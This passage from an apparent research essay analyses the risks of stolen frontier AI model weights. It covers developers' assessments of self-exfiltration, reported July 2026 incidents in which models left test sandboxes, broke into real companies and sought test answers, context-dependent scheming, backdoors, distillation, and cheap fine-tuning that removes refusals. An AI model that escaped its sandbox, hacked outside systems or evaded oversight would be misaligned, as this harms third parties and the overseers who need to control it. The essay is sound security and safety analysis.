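Anthropic partly recognises this, noting that an escaped model would give criminals new places from which to steal the weights, even if the model fails to operate independently. But it treats this risk as an increase in misuse, which it assesses elsewhere in the report. Its judgement of "limited stakes" is about what Opus 4.6 could do for itself and does not cover what a human thief could do with the model.

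The company also argues that catching a model trying to escape might reduce risk by more than a successful escape would increase it, because the failed attempt would give developers clear evidence of misalignment and a reason to act on it. This is plausible for a weak model whose escape would do little damage, but it becomes less persuasive as models improve. The argument does not apply to theft by humans, because catching a thief provides no evidence about whether the model is misaligned.

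### The April and August assessments

The February judgement covered one model, and Anthropic has since built stronger ones. In April, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as significantly more capable than any earlier model, especially at software engineering and cybersecurity, and more capable of working around restrictions. The gap between it and Opus 4.6 was larger than those between previous releases. Mythos Preview could do a wide range of tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days, though not with complete reliability.

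These abilities weaken two of the reasons for considering an escape minor. Software engineering skill would help an escaped model keep itself running, and hacking skill could help it obtain money or computing power. Anthropic kept self-exfiltration among its pathways but dropped the two about outside organisations because it had given the model to only a small group of customers. It rated the overall risk as very low, but higher than for previous models. It also called Mythos Preview its best-aligned release to date, so the model was apparently less inclined to cause serious harm, though more capable of it.

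The April update bases its estimate on two "pillars", alignment and the combination of monitoring and security. As in the previous section's comparison of two developers, the first corresponds to the chance of an attempt and the second to the chance that it gets past the safeguards. Nobody can apply the low overall rating to a stolen copy, which runs without the developer's monitoring, unless they know how much each pillar contributed.

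In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Two months earlier, the summary of a document on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had also listed the risk as "low", but Anthropic corrected this to "very low" to match the assessment in the body of the document. In a later document, Anthropic explained that the August rating reflected greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

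In July, Anthropic disclosed break-ins during outside testing. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also reported a case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic says the models in both sets of tests were intentionally running without their cybersecurity safeguards.

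These incidents are rare examples of how a strong model behaves in real systems with some of its protections off. IBTimes UK reports that the July incidents involved sessions of roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the models could evidently keep working for a long time. Anthropic had doubted that Opus 4.6 could do this after an escape. But the company found no evidence in the July cases that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. The models did not have to pay for their own computing power, so the incidents are weak evidence about whether one could survive alone.

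The August report also sets out its reasoning more formally. It splits misalignment into kinds and estimates the risk from each kind as

*R* = *P* × *H* × *U*,

where *P* is the probability that this kind of misalignment occurs, *H* is the expected harm if it does, and *U* is the fraction of the harm that nothing prevents. For a stolen copy, Anthropic's own measures no longer reduce *U*, although defences elsewhere might.

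How much remains depends on the kind of misalignment:

- Anthropic has seen some misalignment already. It argues that the expected harm is low and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe. After a theft, only the judgement about low expected harm remains.
- A dangerous tendency might appear across a broad range of situations without anyone having noticed it. Anthropic considers this very unlikely, and that judgement survives the theft of an unmodified copy.
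- A dangerous tendency might appear only in certain contexts. Anthropic thinks the expected harm is low, but has less confidence in this. A thief might put the model in exactly those contexts, so this judgement is the most exposed.

All three judgements also depend heavily on the claim that current models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they are doing. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a detailed commentary on the August document, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is probably true for now but will become less so. Mowshowitz also disputes the idea that misalignment is less worrying if it depends on context, because the context could be that the model is confident nobody is testing it, or that it has a lot to gain. A model running on a thief's servers might well be confident that nobody is testing it.

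The August report assesses deliberately created misalignment separately and rates that risk as low, partly because it would be hard to build a capable backdoor into a model during Anthropic's training without the company noticing. A thief who retrains stolen weights does not face this difficulty.

Anthropic argued in August that if a model exfiltrated itself, the company would catch the escape and the harm would probably be mitigated. Mowshowitz finds neither claim convincing, and sees no reason to presume that an escape by Model 2, the company's strongest internal model at the time, would not be "quite bad". He gives no evidence that Model 2 could cause a catastrophe by itself. But a safety argument needs reasons for confidence, and the February reasons relied on a weaker model's limitations. Once a copy had escaped, the company would need other people to find it and shut it down, or some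 reason to think that it would do little harm.

### Would a theft invalidate the assessment?

The February report lists events that would cast doubt on its conclusions for future models, but theft by an outsider is not among them. Under the closest entry, Anthropic would reconsider if it found that a model of similar ability could exfiltrate weights from the company, or if it discovered further security weaknesses that made undetected exfiltration look easier. A real theft would probably expose such weaknesses and so lead to a review, but the review would be about whether the model could escape the same way.

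Two other entries describe conditions that a stolen copy would often meet. Anthropic would reconsider if a newly fine-tuned model were put into broad use without a fresh alignment assessment. It would also reconsider if a new model were deployed in a setting where one of the pathways clearly applied and fewer than 25 technical staff had a meaningful view of its behaviour. Probably no Anthropic staff would have such a view of a stolen copy. But Anthropic wrote these entries for its own future models, and they do not commit it to reassessing a model that was stolen after it was approved.

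Anthropic discusses theft elsewhere in the report, in the section on automated research. It warns that well-resourced attackers could in future steal or manipulate models, and that people could then misuse those models deliberately or give them malign goals. It gives this as a reason to strengthen security as models improve. The sabotage assessment includes no estimate of the risk if that security fails.

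## How likely is it that someone else obtains the weights?

That omission matters more if the security is likely to fail. The chance that a thief gets the weights is roughly the chance that a capable attacker tries, multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Published evidence suggests that a leading state could succeed against today's developers. It is much harder to tell whether one will try, or already has.

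### RAND's five security levels

The usual yardstick comes from a study by RAND, a US research organisation, on how to protect model weights (RAND, 2024). The study sorts attackers into five groups by skill, money and infrastructure, and defines a security level for each. A system at a given level can "likely thwart" the corresponding group and all weaker ones.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples | A typical measure |
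|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, and better ones who attack at random | Logins that need more than a password |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups on low-priority jobs | Weights stored only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Famous hacking gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
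| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The strongest states, concentrating on one target | Advanced isolation from other networks |

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal the weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. The experts helped rate how feasible each attack was for each group of attackers, assuming the victim was an average technology company with roughly SL1 security. RAND then generally assigned the defence against an attack to the lowest security level meant to stop attackers who could plausibly carry it out.

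In its announcement of the study, RAND gives the example that an amateur might have a less than 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable state would have a more than 80% chance.

Each figure is the chance that one step succeeds in a single operation, not the chance of a completed theft. An attacker may need several steps to reach the weights and copy them out, but can also try again after a failure. If each operation has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five independent operations succeeds is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵).

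### Why the top level is hard to reach

RAND says that some of the measures it recommends for protecting weights from the most capable states are not yet feasible. Part of the difficulty is that customers expect a model to be available online at all times, so the developer can't keep the weights on an offline computer. The developer also has to protect them during training, in research, in internal use and on the servers that process customers' requests.

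The likelihood also depends on who the attacker is. According to RAND, the strongest states can tailor their research to one organisation and may have a stock of software flaws that nobody else knows about. Once a state has developed a way into a web browser, it can use it again for very little money. Outsiders who estimate a system's safety from the initial development cost, for example $500,000, may therefore overestimate how safe it is.

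Hackers have breached US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. States can also bribe or blackmail employees, get their own people hired, or tamper with equipment before the developer buys it.

RAND's experts disagreed more about the strongest attackers than about the weaker ones. RAND suspects that its estimates are too low, because only some attacks become public and new methods keep appearing.

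The study also predates most hacking by AI agents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacktivist, several criminals and a state espionage operator who each used AI to run campaigns against many victims. Anthropic thinks these campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. If Anthropic is right, some attackers in RAND's lower groups can now do what only a higher group could do in 2024. Defenders have the same tools, but they have to protect every route to the weights because an attacker needs only one.

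### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing security assessments and two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters, in a story carried by Daily Sabah, said that it could not independently verify the report and that neither company immediately responded to its questions.

ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) includes replies from both companies, in which neither disputed the rating. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed threats would take more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter that required industry and government to cooperate. OpenAI said that the security of its models was a leading priority and that its defences were layered and included AI tools.

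Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Free Press Journal (2026). Rosen considers that level well below what a company needs to defend itself against a state like China.

A company rated just below SL3 might fail to stop the best criminal groups or a disgruntled employee, since SL3 means being able to stop both. Press accounts mostly interpret the rating as safe against criminals but not against states, which would be true of a company that fully met SL3. The rating is also a matter of judgement, because RAND offered its levels as guidelines, not as a pass-or-fail test.

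Progress since 2024 seems slow. That year, RAND listed seven priorities, including giving fewer people access to the weights and hiring outsiders to attempt a break-in. It found none in wide use but thought companies could achieve all of them within a year. Most belong to SL3 or below, and two and a half years later the two companies have apparently not fully met SL3.

### The attackers Anthropic excludes

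The Financial Times relied on anonymous sources, but Anthropic's own publications support the same conclusion. Anthropic calls its current protections for its strongest models ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). The level comes from the company's own scale, and its number matches RAND's SL3 only by coincidence.

In the appendices to its February 2026 report, Anthropic says that ASL-3 aims to protect the weights against most non-state attackers, including criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It explicitly leaves out three kinds of attacker:

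- state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new methods of attack or by recruiting an insider
- about ten non-state groups that have the resources or backing of a state and can develop new attacks from unknown software flaws
- "sophisticated insiders"

Anthropic says that defending against states and sophisticated insiders would take more investment in security than it has achieved so far.

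Anthropic defines "sophisticated" insiders as people who have continuing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. An employee with ordinary computer skills and the right permissions therefore counts as sophisticated. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop disgruntled employees, so Anthropic's stated aim falls short of SL3 in this respect, which fits the reported rating.

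It is less clear how the definition applies to people outside Anthropic. The company sells its models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose staff run the data centres. In an online exchange, a critic argued that executives and data-centre managers at such companies had the opportunity and a motive to take the weights. If they count as sophisticated insiders, Anthropic's protections might not cover theft by hundreds of people at other companies, and few readers of its safety policy would have realised this.

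An Anthropic employee disagreed. As the employee understood it, ASL-3 does cover partners' staff who have physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights, and Anthropic is highly protected against them. The employee added that Anthropic would still treat theft by an attacker ASL-3 excludes as a security incident. The critic doubted that the protection was strong, but conceded that ASL-3 might exclude only tens of people, depending on who has authorised access.

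This dispute depends on how many people at Anthropic's partners have authorised access to the weights, and on how hard it would be for someone next to the machines to copy them without that access. Anthropic has not settled either question publicly. RAND's list of attacks includes both direct physical access and breaking the physical protection of hardware, so copying the weights this way is not far-fetched.

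Anthropic kept the same exclusions in August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the document by the cybersecurity blog rud.is, Anthropic said that no frontier developer could yet stop state attackers and sophisticated insiders. It also gave three reasons to expect the problem to get harder. New computing power comes from providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to attack. Models are improving faster than defences. And as Anthropic closes other ways of getting at its models' abilities, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

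The August report lists ten security controls with caveats on six, but Anthropic has redacted the caveats. Outsiders therefore can't judge how large the gaps are.

### The record of thefts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a leading model's weights as of December 2025. A year later, ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* ("Concern in the US") noted that the Financial Times report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

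RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. These were Meta's first Llama model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. In both cases the developer had given the weights to people outside the company and someone passed them on, so no hacker had to break in. The leaks are therefore weak evidence of how well a closed developer can resist theft by a state, but they show that sharing weights with partners creates a risk even when every partner has agreed to keep them private.

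The lack of reported thefts is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen a closed model. RAND notes that most long-running intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it spoke to said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The thief would also have good reason to keep quiet. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* points out that a state that published a stolen model or sold access to it would probably give itself away. The developer could, for example, train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on the suspected copy. A state that used the model only inside its own agencies would not run this risk.

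Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has secretly stolen a leading model, and that such a theft would have only a 20% chance of being public by now. If no theft has been reported, the analyst should lower the 30% estimate only to about 26%.

Less serious breaches have been reported. In April 2026, according to rud.is, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an access key, which let them use several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it and said nobody had accessed any weights. It could cut the contractors off because it was still running the models.

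### The July 2026 incidents

The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased OpenAI model got out of their sandbox during an internal hacking test, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. They were looking for the answers to the test, and nobody had told them to do this. OpenAI took several days to realise what had happened. The incident differs from self-exfiltration, which is what July 2026 headlines about AI models "escaping" from OpenAI and Anthropic sounded like.

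ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, says that OpenAI later found more affected organisations than it had first reported. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three organisations (the cases mentioned in the previous two sections), in one case as early as April.

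The newsletter Last Week in AI also lists Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot, for a total of four developers whose models reached the live internet in July and August during tests that should have contained them. Models from three of the four attacked other companies' systems.

The UK AI Security Institute, which allowed internet access deliberately, ran one challenge 122 times across several models, according to rud.is. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets on their own initiative. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

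The Center for AI Safety's account mentions stolen test answers and compromised data, but no weights leaving a developer. The models were able to act outside the sandbox, but their weights stayed where they were. The developer was still running inference, so it could stop them as soon as it noticed what they were doing.

The incidents still raise the estimated chance of theft somewhat. They show that current models can break into real companies, and a model that can do this might also be able to attack the systems that hold its own weights. A human thief could also use such a model to attack those systems. The incidents also show that a developer can take days to notice an intrusion that starts on its own computers.

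However, these were hacking tests with the models' usual safeguards switched off. A server that stores weights should also be much better protected than a test sandbox, so breaking out of a sandbox does not imply that a model could break into such a server.

### Distillation

A developer can lose much of a model's value through distillation without losing the weights. RAND includes distillation in its list of 38 attacks, though researchers also use it legitimately to make smaller, cheaper models. Anthropic uses the term "illicit distillation" for a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's abilities without permission, usually through large numbers of fake accounts.

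In September 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of doing this since February, and gave figures for five of them. An exchange is one request and the model's response.

| Company | Exchanges that Anthropic observed | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
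| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The other two companies obtained conversations less directly. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought them from data vendors, and that MiniMax apparently set up a service reselling access to American models so that it could collect its customers' conversations with them.

The five figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, and Alibaba's campaign alone peaked at nearly 3 million a day. By comparison, Anthropic's August report counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts that measurably improve the student model on tasks Anthropic considers high-risk, according to rud.is.

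These are Anthropic's own figures about its competitors, and a count of exchanges does not show how much a student model learned from them. Transformer's July 2026 newsletter *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* says nobody knows how much of the advanced ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3 comes from distillation and how much from its developers' ingenuity. That month, though, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, both described distillation as stealing.

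Distillation matters for control because the original developer never monitors the student model. Anthropic says that its safeguards don't transfer to a distilled model. It also found that a student can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if the conversations it learned from contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning ability is useful for almost everything. So even if the weights were perfectly protected, models with some of the same abilities could still run without the developer's restrictions.

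But outsiders can distill only the models they can use. Anthropic observed no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. Safeguards can also deter distillation. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable 5, gave up because of the model's stronger safeguards, and turned to Opus 4.6 and a model from another American company.

In August Anthropic described its defences against distillation as "not yet highly robust". If those defences improve, companies that now copy models through fake accounts will have to stop or find another method. Those with help from a state could try to steal the weights.

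### Would a theft be worth the trouble?

A capable attacker might still decide against stealing the weights. The files are large, and RAND expects their size to make copying easier to notice and prevent. Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte" and limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. A two-terabyte file takes about 27 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second, about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second, and more than 18 days at 10 megabits per second.

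A limit like this gives the developer time, which is useful only if someone notices the transfer. OpenAI's several days in July would have been enough to send the whole file at the middle speed. A network limit also doesn't stop an insider who can connect a storage device, since a single hard drive can hold several terabytes.

The thief then needs computers to run the model. In 2024 RAND estimated that inference with a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. At that price, $1 million buys at least 200 billion tokens, or about 150 billion words. Newer models may cost more to run, but a state could easily afford enough computing for a hacking unit or a weapons programme. A thief would need far more chips to serve millions of customers, or to run as many copies as a leading developer uses for research.

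China is short of AI chips. According to leaked remarks reported by Transformer, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. The shortage would limit what a Chinese thief could do with a stolen model, but it also makes theft more tempting, because someone who steals a finished model doesn't have to train one.

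Banerjee argues that if open-weight models are only a few months behind, stolen weights add little to what anyone can download. A thief couldn't make much money by selling access either, since large American companies can run models more cheaply. Weights reveal a model's structure but few of the methods used to train it, although an attacker who reaches the weights has probably taken many of those secrets as well. A state that is caught would also face diplomatic consequences and find its targets better defended afterwards.

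Most of these objections apply to models that are already on sale. Banerjee thinks an unreleased model could be much more valuable, particularly if it speeds up AI research. A country that was behind could catch up quickly with a model that made its researchers five times as productive. No open-weight model would be a substitute for it, and nobody outside the developer could distil it.

Anthropic had such an unreleased model, Model 2, in August 2026. Axios reports that the company's staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and producing data, and that there were no plans to release it. Mowshowitz writes that its theft would be "extremely bad" and objects that Anthropic was still protecting the weights only to the ASL-3 standard. A state might also want a model for a narrower purpose, such as breaking encryption. ProtoThema describes growing concern in Washington that the strongest models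 could solve the mathematical problems behind some existing encryption. An intelligence agency would not need many copies for that.

A model is most worth stealing while it is ahead of all others, which may be only a matter of months. If a thief had a 1% chance of success each month (an invented figure), the chance of a theft within a year would be about 11%. The developer would usually have built a better model by then, and an intruder who was still undetected could steal that one too.

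A state probably has little reason to steal an older model that is on general sale, because it can distill the model or use an open-weight rival, though an insider could still leak the weights. A leading state has a strong motive to steal a developer's best internal model and, judging by the developers' own statements, a good chance of succeeding. Control also matters most for that model, because staff rely on it for research and give it extensive access to the company's systems.

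## Which protections stay with the weights after a theft?

A state that stole such a model would leave the developer's monitors and sandboxes behind. Apart from hardware that ties weights to particular machines, anything that restrained the copy would have to be in the weights. That could include the refusals the developer trained into the model, training meant to make those refusals hard to remove, gaps in the model's knowledge, and its aims. None of these is permanent, because the thief can retrain the model, but some take much more time, money or expertise to remove than others.

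### Open-weight models as evidence

Tests on stolen frontier models are not available, so the best evidence comes from open-weight models. Some are now very large. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026, and the news site Forkast reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly, weights) and takes up about 1.56 terabytes as a download. People also have a lot of experience modifying open models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) mentions thousands of open text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards.

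A stolen model would probably be even less prepared for hostile retraining than an open-weight one. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight release, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing what happens when someone retrains the model to do harm. A company that expects to keep its weights private has less reason to run such a test.

The best closed models scored far higher than any open-weight model on *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests. The best open-weight model, gpt-oss 120B, scored 47.1%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 5.6%. But some of a closed model's refusals come from the company's servers, and someone who stole the weights would not face those. When the testers repeated the test on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro a few weeks later, its score had risen by 28 percentage points. Almost all its refusals now came from the API,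 where none had come from before.

Hobbyists can share advice and modified versions of an open model, while a thief has to work in secret. The thief may also have to work with an unfamiliar design and no instructions, but may have a government's budget. Most of the careful experiments on filtering training data are limited by model size. The researchers had to train the models from scratch, so they used ones hundreds or thousands of times smaller than Kimi K3.

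### Trained refusals

Refusal training leaves in place the knowledge a model needs to answer the requests it refuses. Someone who has the weights can get the model to answer them with a little more training, because it has almost nothing new to learn.

A thief can largely remove a model's refusal training by fine-tuning the stolen weights. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen and colleagues largely eliminated refusals from three of Meta's models, the biggest with 70 billion parameters, while preserving their general abilities. The computing for the biggest model cost under $200, according to Toh and Jain (2026) in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, which proposes matching access to a model's risks.

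Refusals in closed models seem no harder to remove. The research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Illusory Safety* (2025) that it could remove DeepSeek-R1's guardrails without making its answers worse, and that the guardrails of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku were also easy to remove. The companies behind those three models let customers fine-tune them through the companies' own services, so they could monitor the process and close accounts, but they could not do this to a thief who had the weights.

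Newer safety training has not clearly made refusals harder to remove. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared recent open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Olmo and Mistral families with their predecessors and found that the newer ones were not uniformly more resistant. Public software now automates the removal, so it no longer takes much expertise. Anthropic's own low-refusal version of Opus shows that refusals can also be removed from a leading closed model.

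A thief may even weaken a model's refusals by accident. Toh and Jain cite work in which retraining on harmless data degraded a model's safety training, so someone who retrained a stolen model only to adapt it to their own language or software could lose some of that training.

In two families of open models, ranging from half a billion to 405 billion parameters, the amount of dangerous ability uncovered by removing the safeguards also increased with model size. A thief with the staff and computers to run a frontier model could probably remove its refusals with little effort.

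### Training meant to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a protection survive retraining. Ordinary safety training adjusts the weights θ to lower *L*(θ), a measure of harmful behaviour. One method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), instead lowers the average of *L*(*A*(θ)), where *A* is a simulated attack that retrains the model to do harm. The developer runs many simulated attacks during training, measures how harmful the model is after each, and adjusts the original weights to make the attacks less effective. Another method, SEAM, is designed to make harmful retraining backfire.

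The inventors of these defences often report that their models withstand retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack them, even the best defences last only several hundred steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights and usually uses a batch of examples, so the two figures are closer than they look. But Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

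Two broader tests were also discouraging. *TamperBench* (2026) tried nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, and found that current defences were largely unsuccessful. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested the defences TAR and SEAM and found them susceptible to simple attacks.

A likely reason is that the developer has to choose the simulated attacks in advance. Casper and colleagues point out that each method trains against only a narrow class of attacks, and a thief can try any other. The thief can also keep a spare copy of the original files, and so loses only time if an attempt backfires.

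Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. A company is unlikely to accept that damage in its best model, especially if it thinks nobody else will ever have the weights.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training and unlearning both try to suppress knowledge the model already has. A developer can instead remove the relevant text from the data for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A thief who wants the missing ability then has to find suitable material and train the model on it, which should take longer than recovering suppressed knowledge.

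O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the main early experiment, reported in *Deep Ignorance*, by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Some models got all the data, while others got data with documents related to biological threats filtered out. The filters used a list of key terms to flag suspicious documents, and in one version a small classifier then checked some of the flagged documents. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

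The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions used as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right, so the researchers set aside the ones that models could guess. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version that hid the other answer choices, and they matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

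The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid a leading defence that developers apply after pretraining.

The financial barrier is low, though. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the filtering would take less than $100 of computing if the attacker already had suitable data. They estimate that one full attack costs roughly $50, so training a model 400 times larger, about the size of Kimi K3, on the same number of tokens would cost around $20,000. It would cost less if the model, like Kimi K3, used only part of its weights for each token.

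O'Brien and colleagues agree that the computing is cheap and expect the data to be harder to obtain. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they suggest that collecting good material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require significant expert help. This would hinder a criminal group more than a state with its own weapons scientists, who could supply the material and the expertise. Filtering may therefore help most if the thief later leaks the model to people with fewer resources.

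In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to leave a larger gap in a model's knowledge by removing individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

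The factor of 7,000 compares ordinary training runs. It doesn't measure how hard an attack would be, because a thief would retrain the model directly on medical text. When Rathi and Radford tried this, overcoming the token filter took 13 times as much text as overcoming a standard unlearning method.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combines filtering with active suppression, interrupting pretraining at regular intervals to push the model away from predicting medical text correctly. A model with about 1 billion parameters trained this way needed 20 times as much retraining as one trained with filtering alone before it predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model. The advantage grew with model size, from threefold in the smallest model tested. But at the 1-billion-parameter size, adding suppression only raised the retraining needed from 0.10 million tokens to 2.09 million, about 0.01%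 of the text used in pretraining.

Maiwald and colleagues tested data filtering on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. They left viral proteins out of the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. This made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins but had little effect on tasks involving other proteins. Retraining the models on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, and cost no more than about $80 in chip time even for the largest model.

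The experiments gave conflicting results on how the retraining needed, as a share of a model's original training, changes with model size. Maiwald and colleagues found that, on their main measure, this share rose for larger models, while Rathi and Radford found that it fell. Neither trend can be safely extrapolated to a model a thousand times larger.

### What filtering cannot cover

A model can use information it never learned if someone supplies it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models did well. Adding a defence that disrupts the model's processing of harmful material prevented this, but no defence they tried withstood retraining combined with supplying the text.

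This is a serious limit because a thief can connect a stolen model to the internet or to a private library. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is easy to find, a person could look it up without the model. That may be true of a single fact, but a strong model could also combine many papers and work out what they imply for a particular problem. Human experts search their own subject better than outsiders do, so a model ignorant of biology might search it badly too. Casper and colleagues had found no direct test of this in large models.

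Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for niche topics, and cite a test in which one attempt at filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, which overlaps heavily with defensive security. A developer that wants to sell a coding agent can hardly filter out everything that would help the agent find flaws in software. This is a large gap, because hacking is one of the most likely uses of a stolen model.

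Developers may also want to keep the dangerous knowledge available to some customers. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests ways to confine unwanted knowledge to a small part of the network that the developer can remove after training. Maiwald and colleagues see an advantage in producing two versions of a model, one with the knowledge for trusted users and one without. But if the full version is on the company's servers, a thief can take it, so removing the knowledge from the other version might not protect against theft.

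### Good aims, with and without retraining

If a thief runs the stolen model unchanged, the model keeps whatever good aims it had and may refuse some of the thief's requests. Some thieves might accept this, such as a company that wants help with ordinary software and would rarely be refused. A hacking unit would soon meet refusals and have an obvious reason to retrain the model.

After that, the developer's alignment findings no longer apply to the thief's copy. Toh and Jain point out that when people modify an openly released model, nothing ensures that anyone tests the new versions before use. If the model was stolen, outsiders may not even know such versions exist.

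Retraining does not always give a model harmful aims. In Anthropic's low-refusal variants, compliance with requests changed much more than unprompted behavior. A thief would usually want an obedient model, not one that schemes against everybody, including the thief. But an obedient model serving a harmful user is dangerous even without hidden aims. A careless thief could also make the model less reliable, which is one reason to monitor it.

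Filtering training data is unlikely to make a model's good aims permanent. O'Brien and colleagues examined models whose developers had removed toxic and other harmful text from the training data. These models did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suspect that scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small number of documents, while a tendency to be toxic or to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on such knowledge. If they are right, keeping bad behaviour out of the training data is not enough to keep a model well-behaved. This explanation is still a hypothesis, and the researchers did not test for scheming.

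A control result cannot fill the gap, because control is supposed to work even if the model's aims are bad. The better the safeguards contain a bad model, the weaker a pass is as evidence about the model's aims. Suppose a developer is 80% confident that its model has good aims. A model with good aims would certainly pass the control evaluation, and a model with bad aims would pass 99% of the time. After a pass, the developer should be only 80.2% confident that the model has good aims.

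In many control evaluations, testers instruct the model to attack, so its attempts show how well it can attack when told to rather than whether it would choose to. Records from ordinary monitored use tell us more about the model's aims because it acts without such instructions.

### What tests of ability are still worth

Tests for dangerous abilities remain useful after a theft because they measure what the weights can do. If a developer has found that its model can break into well-defended networks, the stolen copy can presumably do so too. In the earlier sum *R* = *R*₁ + *p* × *R*₂, these tests help estimate *R*₂, the risk if someone runs the model without protections.

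Capability test results are a poor guide to what a thief could do with a model if the developer tested it with its refusals switched on. A model that scores zero because it refuses every question may still be able to answer them all. A better test is to retrain the model to be as harmful as possible, as a thief might, and then measure what it can do. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI did this with gpt-oss and reported that the retrained versions did not reach its threshold for high capability. That result would still be informative if gpt-oss were a closed model that had been stolen.

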